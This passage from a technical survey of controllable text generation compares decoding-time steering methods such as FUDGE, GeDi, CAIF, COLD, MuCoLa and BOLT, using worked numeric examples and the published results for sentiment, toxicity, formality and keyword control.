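As before, a larger λ strengthens the control. A program can apply the rule directly: append each candidate token to the text, run the classifier, multiply and rescale. With invented classifier scores, the film review comes out like this:

| Candidate | Language model | Classifier | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
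| dull | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| fine | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| wonderful | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Reweighting is the same as adding λ log p(a | …) to each candidate's logit, so unlike PPLM, it changes the logits directly. There is no relaxation gap because the classifier receives only real tokens. Flat gradients in the classifier do no harm as long as the candidates' scores differ.

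The classifier runs once per candidate token, so a 100-token review with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes five million calls. Considering only the 100 most probable tokens at each step cuts this to 10,000. The number stays this low only because the program chooses one token at a time. Two positions with 100 candidates each have 10,000 combinations and three have a million, so there is more reason to use a gradient when many tokens have to change together.

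Dathathri and colleagues had already tested this rule as a baseline, with the same sentiment classifier and λ = 1. It produced the right sentiment in 18.9% of passages, compared with 61.1% for PPLM. But PPLM used ten updates, a chosen step size and the best of ten samples, while the baseline had no strength setting. For topics, the baseline multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, and 35.7% of its passages were on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference to words outside the list. Multiplying the probabilities of listed words can't make related words more likely, but in one PPLM passage about science, "question" and "philosophers" appear before any listed word.

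A better scorer removes that limitation. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would meet the condition. Every prefix of a labelled text serves as a training example. At each step, FUDGE takes the language model's 200 most probable next tokens and multiplies each token's probability by its classifier score. When steered towards the topic of space, it wrote "mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on the list of topic words, because the phrase made a later mention of "Earth" more likely. So a steering method can plan ahead without changing the language model's hidden states.

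### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score every token without a separate call for each. They trained a small language model that writes in either of two classes, depending on a code at the start of the text. With equal class frequencies, Bayes' rule turns it into a classifier:

p(positive | text) = p(text | positive) / (p(text | positive) + p(text | negative))

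One pass with each code gives the probabilities of all next tokens, and the two passes can run in parallel. Suppose earlier tokens favour neither class, and "wonderful" has a probability of 0.020 under the positive code and 0.002 under the negative one. Its score is then 0.020/0.022, or 0.91. A word like "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative film reviews, so its score stays near 0.5. A model trained on film reviews can therefore steer text about other subjects without turning it into a film review.

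*DExperts* (2021) uses two language models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text, and shifts the frozen model's logits by the difference between their outputs.

| Method | Extra work for each new token |
|---|---|
| PPLM | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes through the main model |
| FUDGE | 200 scores from a small classifier |
| GeDi | 2 parallel passes through a smaller language model |
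| DExperts | 2 passes, one each through the expert and the anti-expert |

Krause and colleagues measured how long GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters took to generate each token: 0.060 seconds without control, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. *DExperts* reports that, in a different set-up, both GeDi and DExperts were about 100 times faster than PPLM.

GeDi improved on PPLM much more in speed than in control. Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of book chapters and found that GeDi controlled sentiment only slightly better than PPLM.

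Yang and Klein report a much larger gap. Their task was to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter, given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-2 21% and PPLM never. But PPLM's classifiers take GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, while FUDGE's take the text itself, and PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that the hidden layer doesn't hold the relevant information in an accessible form. No gradient could have helped PPLM here, because its score did not measure the target.

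### Ordinary classifiers and a large gap

*Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) went back to the plain rule. Its method, CAIF sampling, applies an off-the-shelf classifier to the 100 most probable tokens. One practical argument for the method is that classifiers are widely available. The model-sharing site Hugging Face then listed about 10,000 text classifiers, while a search for class-conditional language models found 23.

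CAIF steers away from toxic text by multiplying each token's probability by p(toxic)^−5. This separates mild cases much more sharply than the more obvious factor, (1 − p(toxic))^5. A token with a toxicity of 0.01 gains a factor of 100,000 over one with 0.1, compared with only 1.6 under the obvious factor. In tests on 1,000 prompts, the negative exponent produced less toxic text with better perplexity.

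Sitdikov and colleagues then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which a separate classifier rated at least one continuation toxic.

| Method | Sampling rule | Perplexity | Prompts with toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | top-p | 25.5 | 43.1% |
| PPLM | top-p | 32.6 | 40.0% |
| GeDi | top-p | 60.0 | 11.2% |
| DExperts | top-p | 32.4 | 7.5% |
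| DExperts | top-k | 20.2 | 6.4% |
| CAIF | top-k | 15.0 | 3.3% |

The perplexities are not comparable across the table because CAIF sampled from the 20 most probable tokens (top-k), while most of the others sampled from the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability (top-p). Switching DExperts to top-k lowered its perplexity from 32.4 to 20.2. The same switch hardly changed its toxicity, so the sampling rule can't explain the gap between 40.0% for PPLM and 3.3% for CAIF. The difference in classifiers might explain it, since CAIF used a full BERT model trained to detect toxicity, while PPLM's published version uses a single layer on top of GPT-2.

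Text made of real tokens can still fool the classifier. With an exponent of −10 and no gradients, CAIF continued "Her death was first" with "celebrated widely nationwide thanks to her remarkable accomplishments", which the classifier does not rate as toxic.

CAIF is also slow on long texts. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) explain in *ARM* that a BERT-style classifier has to reprocess the text from the start for every new token, while a left-to-right model can store and reuse its earlier results. Sitdikov and colleagues found that CAIF was about as fast as GeDi and DExperts up to 50 tokens but slower beyond that. They halved the classifier's work, with almost no loss of control, by calling it only where the language model's choice was uncertain.

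### Control against fluency

Comparing methods at a single control strength can favour whichever has the better setting. Gu, Feng and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted control against perplexity in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (2022). They fitted a line to the smooth part of each curve. The line's slope measures how much perplexity rises for a given gain in control, so a lower slope is better.

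For sentiment, each method had to generate positive text after "My dog died" and "The food is awful". PPLM and FUDGE used the same training data and the same classifier, so this is one of the closest comparisons of a gradient with reweighting. For every ten percentage points of added positivity, perplexity rose by about 14 points with PPLM (a slope of 137) and 7 with FUDGE (a slope of 72). The slopes for GeDi and DExperts were 82 and 65. At each method's best setting, human raters also rated FUDGE above PPLM for fluency (3.20 against 2.73) and for sentiment.

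But the sampling rule differed here too. PPLM drew from the top 10 tokens and FUDGE from the top 200, so the unsteered text had a perplexity of 22 under PPLM's rule and 58 under FUDGE's.

For topics, both methods sampled from the top 10 tokens, and the order reversed. PPLM had the lower slope on all six topics, for example 9 against 20 for military text and 3 against 25 for science. This is consistent with the bag-of-words score needing no soft token, but it could also be because Gu and colleagues measured control by counting listed words, whose probability PPLM directly increases. When people rated the military texts, FUDGE scored higher on topic (50% against 41%) and about the same on fluency.

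Gu and colleagues blame much of the lost fluency on steering at the wrong moment. After "one of the world's first", PPLM at high strength produced "war weapons" in a text about potatoes, and a little later "war war for war". Their method, CAT-PAW, multiplies the steering strength by the total probability that the unsteered model gives to a list of target words, divided by a threshold, so control is stronger where one of those words would fit.

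| Sentiment control | Slope without CAT-PAW | Slope with CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 137 | 57 |
| GeDi | 82 | 36 |
| DExperts | 65 | 30 |
| FUDGE | 72 | 18 |

With this change, PPLM has a lower slope than the original FUDGE. When to steer therefore mattered at least as much as whether to use a gradient or reweighting. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gradient by keeping the classifier, sampling rule, timing and tuning effort the same. They do show that steering one token at a time can work well without a gradient, and that PPLM's gradient required a great deal of computation.

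### Replacing the classifier with a table

By 2026, alternatives to PPLM no longer used even a classifier. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that counts how often each token occurs in texts with the target property and in texts without it. For each token, SWAI computes the difference in log-odds between the two sets and divides it by its standard error, so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores by chance. In a collection of requests to Wikipedia editors, for instance, "Thanks" scores 11.9 for politeness.

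While the language model writes, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens, looks up their scores and adds 1.5 to the logits of the higher-scoring half. This multiplies their odds against the other half by about 4.5. The extra computation is negligible.

An and colleagues tested SWAI on Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the generated news articles matched the requested reading level (elementary, intermediate or advanced). The success rate was 84.5%, compared with 37.1% when the instructions were only in the prompt. Prompting alone is a weak baseline here because this version of Llama was not trained to follow instructions. Three human judges recognized the intended level in 78% of cases for elementary, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced. Reducing the shift from 1.5 to 1.0 lowered the success rate to 64.7%, and raising it to 2.0 or more also lowered accuracy.

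Shuffling the scores among the tokens cut accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the table for advanced text when the request was for elementary text cut accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%. So the control comes from the scores in the table, not from disturbing the logits in general.

The comparison also includes GeDi and DExperts, but no method that uses a gradient. It covers reading level, politeness and toxicity, which depend heavily on vocabulary. A fixed table gives a token the same score in every context, so it would favour "wonderful" even after "The film was not". The table's list of the 50 most toxic tokens contains insults and obscenities, but also "woman" and "black". Steering away from toxicity with this table makes those words less likely in harmless sentences too. A classifier with access to the whole sentence can in principle avoid this mistake.

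## 2020–2023: Optimizing the logits of a whole passage

When a language model generates text from left to right, it cannot change the words it has already chosen. After it writes "The film was dull", later gradients cannot replace "dull", even though the classifier scores the review as a whole. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups therefore treated the whole passage as a draft and used the gradient to revise every position at once.

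The draft is a matrix of logits, with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token draft has about a million logits. Softmax turns each row into a soft token. The language model and the classifier take the soft tokens as input, and one backward pass computes the gradient with respect to every logit.

Optimizing the logits of a whole passage together lets later words change earlier ones. Suppose a review has to read "The film was ___, and I can't wait to see it again." The language model gives this ending a higher probability after "wonderful" than after "dull", so following the gradient of that probability raises the logit of "wonderful" in the gap.

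However, the gradient estimates the effect of each change as if everything else stayed the same. For example, the draft "The film was not wonderful" would become positive if either "not" were replaced with "truly" or "wonderful" with "dull". But the gradient may point to both changes, which would produce "The film was truly dull". Small steps reduce this risk because the program recomputes the gradient after each one, but they also make the method slow.

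Nearly all of the experiments used versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Energies and Langevin dynamics

The weighted sum of a fluency loss and a score loss is an energy, E. It defines a probability for every text:

p(text) = exp(−E(text)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, but the gradient of log p is −∇E because Z does not depend on the text. With a weight of λ = 1 on the score loss, p is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for positive reviews. In the earlier table of invented reviews, "The film was dull." had a loss of 23.0 and "The film was slow but moving." had 24.2, so a correct sampler would produce the first about 3.4 times as often as the second.

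Gradient descent on E heads for a single low-energy draft. Langevin dynamics adds noise to each step:

y ← y − η∇E(y) + ε

Here y is the matrix of logits, η is the step size and ε is fresh random noise for every entry in the matrix. The noise helps the draft escape mediocre solutions and makes separate runs end in different texts. In theory, with very small steps and noise of variance 2η, the process visits drafts in proportion to exp(−E). The methods of this period instead reduced the noise over the run, and the texts they produced may not have followed the intended distribution.

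### DELOREAN: filling the gap in a story

*Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DELOREAN, a method for writing the missing middle of a story. In one example, Ray is making his daughter a swing, and at the end he runs to make sure she is okay. DELOREAN has to write what happened in between. The score loss is the negative log-probability that the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 assigns to the known ending given the draft. This loss needs no classifier or labelled data.

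1. GPT-2 continues the beginning of the story for 15 tokens, and its logits fill the matrix.
2. In the backward pass, 20 gradient steps on the score loss change the logits.
3. In the forward pass, GPT-2 reads the soft tokens from left to right and computes fresh logits for each position. The new row is 0.88 times the fresh logits plus 0.12 times the logits from the backward pass.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run 20 times, and each round produces one candidate text. BERT then ranks the candidates by how well they fit the sentences around them.

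The forward pass takes the place of a fluency loss, and its weight of 0.88 makes its ranking of tokens hard to change. If the forward logit for "dull" is 1.5 higher than the one for "wonderful", the backward logit for "wonderful" must be more than 11 higher than the one for "dull" to reverse the order. Changes from the backward pass also accumulate little over the rounds, because each round keeps only 12% of the previous logits.

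Crowdworkers rated how well each middle sentence fitted the rest of the story, and the paper converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. All the systems had the ending in their input.

| System | Fits the beginning | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| GPT-2, best of 20 by BERT ranking | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DELOREAN | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
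| GPT-2 trained on the task | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| Human writers | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

Ranking candidates without the gradient raised the overall rating from 0.108 to 0.236. DELOREAN's gradient passes added a smaller gain of 0.061 and helped especially with the ending.

In a second task, DELOREAN had to rewrite a story's ending to fit a changed fact early in the story, while staying close to the original ending. The score loss measured the distance between the draft and the original ending. DELOREAN's endings stayed closer to the original than those of ranked GPT-2 (1.54 against 1.25 in human ratings), but fitted the changed story less well (1.66 against 1.8). The program processed the three-sentence endings one sentence at a time to keep backpropagation effective. The paper does not report perplexity or running time.

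### MUCOCO: thresholds instead of fixed weights

DELOREAN's mixing weight and the λ in an energy both have to be set by hand. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, gave two reasons why fixed weights work badly. The losses may have very different scales, so that the smaller one has little effect on the optimization, and some good compromises can't be selected by any weight. Suppose three reviews have fluency losses of 20, 26 and 30, and score losses of 3.0, 1.5 and 0. The first has the lowest weighted total when λ is below about 3.3, and the third when λ is above that, so no weight selects the second.

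Their method, MUCOCO, minimizes the fluency loss on the condition that the score loss stays below a threshold ε. With ε = 2, it would prefer the middle review. To require a probability of at least 0.5 for the positive class, ε is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The condition enters the objective with a multiplier λ that changes during the run:

L = −log p_LM(text) + λ(score loss − ε)

λ ← max(0, λ + η₂(score loss − ε))

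Gradient descent updates the draft to lower L, while gradient ascent updates λ to raise it. If the classifier gives the draft a probability of 0.05, the score loss is 3.0, and with MUCOCO's η₂ of 2.0 the multiplier grows by 4.6 in one step. Once the draft meets the condition, λ shrinks towards zero, until only fluency affects the updates. Because λ takes time to shrink, the draft's probability can swing back and forth across the threshold, so MUCOCO adds a term that damps the swings.

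In early trials, the drafts met the conditions quickly but read badly. Kumar and colleagues compare them to inputs that attackers construct to fool classifiers. To avoid this, they start with a loose threshold of 10 for the classifier's loss, which leaves only the fluency loss active, and tighten it between steps 40 and 80 of 100.

MUCOCO stores probabilities in its matrix instead of logits. It uses the straight-through estimator to feed the networks only the most probable token at each position, because feeding them mixtures had slowed convergence. Each update multiplies a token's probability p_i by exp(−ηg), where g is the gradient with respect to that probability, and then rescales the row. This is equivalent to subtracting ηg from the token's logit, without the factor p_i, so the update avoids the saturation of softmax.

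The main test was to rewrite 1,312 informal sentences in a formal style. The base model was a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 that Kumar and colleagues had trained for such rewriting. They used separate classifiers to evaluate grammar and formality.

| Method | Grammatical | Formal | Meaning kept (similarity score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91% | 78% | 0.69 |
| FUDGE, formality | 90% | 85% | 0.71 |
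| MUCOCO, formality only | 89% | 93% | 0.67 |
| MUCOCO, meaning only | 92% | 87% | 0.73 |
| MUCOCO, formality and meaning | 93% | 92% | 0.71 |

Using the formality classifier's gradient alone lost some of the meaning, and adding the conditions on meaning restored it. But those conditions alone also raised formality from 78% to 87%, so the classifier's gradient accounts for only part of the rise to 92%. MUCOCO also tries eleven lengths for each sentence and keeps the best result, which is another form of selection.

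Control was much weaker in French-to-English translation of informal film subtitles. With conditions on both formality and meaning, MUCOCO raised the share of formal translations from 0% to 23%, while the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 42.1 to 39.8. FUDGE reached 6% with a BLEU score of 39.2. MUCOCO took about 90 minutes to translate about 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE and two to five minutes for ordinary search.

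### COLD: sampling with soft logits

MUCOCO searches for one best text. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses Langevin dynamics to generate several samples to choose from. Its matrix contains logits, which can take any value, because the random noise added by Langevin dynamics could push a probability below zero.

COLD returns to fixed weights. Its fluency term compares each row with the distribution that the language model predicts after reading the soft tokens before it:

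fluency loss = −Σ_t Σ_v p_LM(v | soft tokens before t) log q_t(v)

Here q_t is the softmax of row t. The direct gradient for a logit in that row is q_t(v) − p_LM(v), so the term pulls every row towards the language model's prediction. (The paper defines the energy with a minus sign in front of its goodness functions, but omits the sign in the formulas for the three tasks.)

A sentiment loss fits into the same update, although Qin and colleagues did not test sentiment. Suppose the row after "The film was" has a logit of 1.0 for each of three tokens, "dull", "fine" and "wonderful", and the language model still gives "dull" the highest probability. Suppose the classifier's loss has a slope of +1.5 with respect to the share of "dull" in the mixture, −0.5 for "fine" and −2.0 for "wonderful". With a weight of 0.5 on each loss, a temperature of 1 and COLD's step size of 0.1, the update is as follows.

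| Token | Row | Language model | Fluency gradient | Score gradient | Weighted sum | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.30 | +0.61 | +0.16 | −0.016 |
| fine | 0.33 | 0.23 | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.002 |
| wonderful | 0.33 | 0.14 | +0.19 | −0.56 | −0.18 | +0.018 |

COLD then adds random noise to each logit. Midway through a run, the noise has a typical size of 0.1, so the draws might be +0.05, −0.12 and +0.03, which gives new logits of 1.034, 0.878 and 1.048. The noise outweighs the gradient in this single step, but the gradient points in roughly the same direction at each step while the noise partly cancels out. After about 30 such steps, the gradient's total effect on the logit for "wonderful" is larger than the noise's. This example leaves out the row's effect on the language model's predictions for later rows. COLD takes 2,000 steps, during which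 the noise shrinks from 1 to 0.01.

When filling in the middle of a story with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, COLD wrote sentences that people rated 2.96 out of 5 for how well they fitted both the beginning and the ending, compared with 2.87 for DELOREAN. COLD's sentences fitted the ending better (3.06 against 2.83) but the beginning worse (4.00 against 4.23), as one would expect given how heavily DELOREAN weights its forward pass. COLD also scored slightly higher for grammar (4.44 against 4.30).

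Another task was to write a sentence containing a given set of words. COLD included 94.5% of the words, and NeuroLogic, a search method designed for this task, included 91.0%. But COLD's sentences had a perplexity of 55.0, nearly twice NeuroLogic's 28.6, and people also found them less fluent.

A single sample took 33.6 seconds in the story-rewriting task. With a 355-million-parameter model, it took 22.7 seconds, about a third less than with Mix-and-Match. Mix-and-Match proposes changes to real tokens and accepts or rejects them according to their energy, without using the energy's gradient.

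### The rounding problem

After the last step, COLD must turn soft tokens into real ones. Picking the highest logit in each row can undo the optimization. Suppose one row ends with 0.51 for "truly" and 0.49 for "not", and the next with 0.51 for "dull" and 0.49 for "wonderful". The classifier has been scoring a blend of four phrases, two of them positive, but rounding each row separately produces "truly dull". Even when the chosen tokens fit together, the relaxation gap remains.

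COLD therefore rounds the logits to tokens from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's k most probable tokens given the real tokens so far and picks the one with the highest logit in the matrix. This makes the text more fluent but can undo the gain in the score. If k is 2 and the candidates after "The film was" are "dull" and "fine", COLD cannot choose "wonderful", however high the optimization has raised its logit.

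Qin and colleagues used k = 2 for writing the middle of a story and k = 5 for the other tasks. With k = 2, the language model's candidates allow at most 1,024 texts for a ten-token draft. The program also always admits the required keywords as candidates, so some of COLD's success in including keywords comes from the rounding rule.

Raising k from 2 to 10 increased the rating for fit with the ending from 2.88 to 3.09 but lowered the grammar rating from 4.38 to 4.09. At k = 100, the grammar rating fell to 3.80, and fit with the ending was no better than at k = 10.

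### MuCoLa: moving from one real token to another

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, removed the final rounding by rounding after every step. Their method, MuCoLa, stores one embedding per position instead of a row of logits:

e ← the token embedding nearest to e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) z

Here z is random noise, and β falls from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps, out of at most 250. In early trials without the move to the nearest token embedding, most low-energy results were garbled. The energy uses thresholds and changing multipliers, as in MUCOCO, so once a draft meets the conditions, only the language model's loss remains.

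Rounding at every step prevents small improvements from accumulating. In the earlier one-dimensional example, "bad" has an embedding of −2, "fine" 0 and "good" +2, and the slope of the loss at "bad" is −0.881. Without noise, a step size of 1 moves the embedding to −1.12, which rounds back to "bad". A step size of 1.2 moves it to −0.94, which rounds to "fine". MuCoLa therefore increases the step size when the text stops changing. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) points out that rounding also complicates the standard statistical correction for Langevin steps, which would require a high-dimensional integral.

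Kumar and colleagues optimized embeddings instead of logits partly to save memory. For 20 tokens, a matrix of logits has about a million entries, while embeddings of 1,280 numbers each need only 25,600. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes and one classifier, they could generate 500 tokens with embeddings but only 20 with vocabulary-sized rows. A million numbers take only about 4 megabytes, so memory for these rows alone cannot explain the limit of 20. COLD also ran 32 passages of 20 tokens at once on a single GPU, with a model twice as large. The limit probably owes much to the particular program. Kumar and colleagues also cite slow convergence as a disadvantage of optimizing logits through a softmax.

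Using embeddings also restricts the choice of classifier, because the classifier must share the language model's embedding table. Kumar and colleagues had to retrain their classifier, while CAIF could use an off-the-shelf one.

For sentiment, they used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to generate positive continuations of 20 tokens from 15 prompts. They evaluated the results with an independent classifier. The last column measures variety as the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the text.

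| Method | Positive | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.3% | 38.6 | 0.90 |
| FUDGE | 79.3% | 10.3 | 0.80 |
| GeDi | 99.7% | 268.7 | 0.87 |
| DExperts | 95.4% | 55.4 | 0.89 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.81 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | 96.0% | 28.9 | 0.77 |

MuCoLa with two classifiers matched DExperts at a much lower perplexity, although its second classifier was trained on extra data. Language models give high probability to repetition, so perplexity below that of ordinary GPT-2 text doesn't indicate better writing. MuCoLa's 50-token texts included passages such as "the people were the most beautiful, the people were the most kind". When people compared the shorter texts, they preferred MuCoLa's for positivity in 23.3% of judgements and DExperts' in 16.7%, but DExperts received slightly more votes for fluency.

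In the keyword task, 99.7% of MuCoLa's texts contained all the required words. Perplexity was again a misleading measure of fluency. MuCoLa's texts had a lower perplexity than NeuroLogic's (23.5 against 28.6), but people rated them as less fluent (2.29 against 2.53 out of 3).

In tests on 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, MuCoLa produced at least one toxic continuation for 8.8% of prompts, compared with 11.8% for DExperts and 52.0% for plain GPT-2. Perplexity was 29.9 for MuCoLa and 38.2 for DExperts. Human judges saw little difference in toxicity between MuCoLa's and DExperts' outputs.

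MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right generation, and the user has to set the output length in advance. It also failed about 90% of the time when asked for positive text containing a typically negative word, or negative text containing a typically positive one. Such text is possible, as in the review "slow but moving", but following the gradient rarely produced it.

### BOLT: learning biases for ordinary generation

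Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, argued that COLD and MuCoLa are slow because they adjust positions without using the way each token depends on the ones before it. BOLT goes back to writing from left to right, but does so several times. For each position t it learns a set of biases b_t and adds them to the language model's logits:

logits_t = language model's logits_t + (1 − t/L) b_t

L is the length of the text. The program picks the token with the highest total and feeds it back to the language model, as in ordinary generation. When the text is complete, the classifier rates it, and the program updates all the biases by backpropagation and generates the text again. For sentiment, it does this at most eight times and keeps the text with the lowest energy.

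BOLT uses the original straight-through estimator, which leaves out the softmax derivative, so the factor p_i does not appear here either. In the running example, the language model's logits are 2.0 for "dull", 1.0 for "fine" and 0.5 for "wonderful", and the biases start at zero, so the first text contains "dull". Suppose the slopes of the energy are again +1.5, −0.5 and −2.0. Near the start of the text the factor 1 − t/L is close to 1, and a plain gradient step of size 0.5 gives

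b = −0.5 × (+1.5, −0.5, −2.0) = (−0.75, +0.25, +1.00)

The new totals are 1.25, 1.25 and 1.50, so the second text contains "wonderful". The language model then takes "wonderful" as input before it predicts the rest, so the remaining words can fit it. In COLD, the other rows would have to change over many small steps to fit the new word.

Unlike this example, the actual program learns 1,280 numbers per position and uses the language model's output layer to turn them into 50,257 biases. It also replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent size. This scaling matters because BOLT's score loss is −p instead of −log p, so its gradient shrinks toward zero on clearly negative texts. Adam enlarges the combined gradient of score and fluency, but it cannot restore the balance between them if the score's part has become tiny.

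Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,800 short texts, half with a positive target and half with a negative one. An independent classifier produced the values in the sentiment column.

| Method | Maximum steps | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 400 | 55.1% | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| MuCoLa | 250 | 86.6% | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Mix-and-Match | no gradient steps | 85.0% | 66.8 | 1.6 |
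| BOLT | 8 | 80.1% | 8.1 | 13.8 |

At these speeds, 20 tokens take about 1.5 seconds with BOLT, 10 with COLD and 25 with MuCoLa. When people chose the most fluent of three texts, they picked BOLT's 74.4% of the time, Mix-and-Match's 15.6% and MuCoLa's 10.0%. But BOLT controlled sentiment less well than MuCoLa. People recognized the intended sentiment 56.7% of the time in BOLT's texts and 65.0% of the time in MuCoLa's.

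COLD did barely better than the 50% or so expected from a program that ignored the target sentiment. Even the classifier that steered it rated only 61.5% of its texts as having the right sentiment. Rounding may have undone the gain, but Liu and colleagues also ran COLD for only 400 steps instead of its usual 2,000, and it was designed for other tasks.

They also compared steering more strongly early in the text with steering more strongly late. When the biases weakened towards the end, 79.7% of 50-token texts had the right sentiment, with a perplexity of 7.4. When the biases strengthened, 72.0% did, but perplexity was lower, at 4.8. An early change influences more of the text, because it affects everything the language model writes after it.

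On 1,000 prompts that can lead to toxic text, BOLT had the lowest automatic toxicity scores. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 11.1% of prompts, compared with 14.2% for MuCoLa and 23.9% for COLD. Human judges found little difference, labelling 15.5% of BOLT's texts as toxic, 16.0% of MuCoLa's and 16.9% of COLD's.

BOLT lost its advantage in fluency when a sentence had to contain four or five given words. It covered 99.2% of the words, but its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 25.9 for MuCoLa and 18.6 for COLD, the other two gradient methods. Liu and colleagues explain that optimizing for up to 100 rounds, instead of eight, disrupted the text the language model would otherwise have written.

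## 2021–2025: Whether gradient steps sample the intended text

COLD and MuCoLa add noise to their gradient steps to sample from an energy U, so each text should appear in proportion to exp(−U). A high share of positive reviews doesn't show that the proportions are right, because a program could also reach a high share by returning the same positive review every time.

Optimizing and sampling can produce very different texts. Suppose one repetitive review has an energy of 20 and 100,000 ordinary reviews have an energy of 30 each. An optimizer moves toward the repetitive review because it has the lowest energy. Under the target distribution, that review is about 22,000 times as probable as each ordinary one, but the ordinary reviews together are 4.5 times as probable as the repetitive one, so a correct sampler would return the repetitive review in only 18% of draws.

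### The acceptance test

The standard way to get the proportions right is the Metropolis–Hastings test. The program holds a current text x, proposes a new text x′ with probability q(x′ | x), and accepts the new text with probability

min(1, exp(U(x) − U(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

If the program rejects the proposal, it keeps x and counts it again. The test needs only the difference between the two energies, so the unknown constant Z cancels. As long as the proposals can eventually reach every text, the program ends up visiting texts in the right proportions. A poor proposal only makes this take longer, possibly far too long. But the program must be able to compute q for both the move and its reverse.

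Proposing random tokens is impractical for text because nearly every random change ruins the sentence and is rejected. Gibbs sampling instead redraws one token at a time from its probability distribution given all the other tokens. This requires computing the energy of every possible replacement, which takes 50,257 evaluations per position with GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Estimating every substitution from one gradient

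Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, replaced these evaluations with a first-order estimate:

U(x′) − U(x) ≈ ∇U(x)·(x′ − x)

Here x and x′ are texts written as one-hot vectors. For a single substitution, the right-hand side is the new token's gradient entry minus the old token's, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every token at every position. This is the same kind of linear forecast as in the soft-token gradient, but it starts from a real text and is used to choose another real text, so the networks never receive a mixture of tokens.

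Gibbs with Gradients proposes one substitution at a time, with probability proportional to exp(−½ × estimated change in energy), and then applies the Metropolis–Hastings test. The factor of ½ is a compromise, because a larger factor would favour low energies more strongly but lower the acceptance rate by making the reverse move less probable.

The three-token example shows why the test matters. The embeddings are +2 for "good", 0 for "fine" and −2 for "bad". If the language model finds all three equally likely, the correct proportions depend only on the classifier's loss and are 59%, 33% and 8%. At "good", the gradient again predicts that switching to "bad" would raise the loss by 0.48, when the true increase is 2.00. The program therefore proposes "bad" 47% of the time, but the test accepts only 20% of these proposals. The test makes the long-run proportions exactly right. Without it, they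 would be 42%, 30% and 28%, with "bad" appearing more than three times as often as it should.

Grathwohl and colleagues prove that using the estimate instead of the true energy differences reduces efficiency by at most a constant factor. The sampler keeps at least a fraction exp(−½LD²) of its original efficiency, where D is the length of the longest allowed move and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. Swapping one one-hot vector for another gives D² = 2, so the fraction is exp(−L). This bound is useful for a smooth energy, but at L = 10 it guarantees only 0.005% of the original efficiency, so it isn't useful for a deep network whose slope changes sharply between tokens.

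A preliminary test on text used a small energy model trained on sentences of at most 20 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. The sampler had about 200,000 possible substitutions at each step, and just over 70% of its proposals were accepted, which is remarkably high for a linear estimate. However, the energy model had learned from samples that this same sampler produced, which may have made its energy unusually easy to sample from, whereas a frozen GPT-2 has had no such training.

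### Changing all positions at once

Gibbs with Gradients changes one token per step, which is slow when several words have to change together. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, designed a proposal that can change every position after a single gradient computation. For position i, it draws the new token from

q(x′_i | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇_iU(x)·(x′_i − x_i) − ‖x′_i − x_i‖²/(2α))

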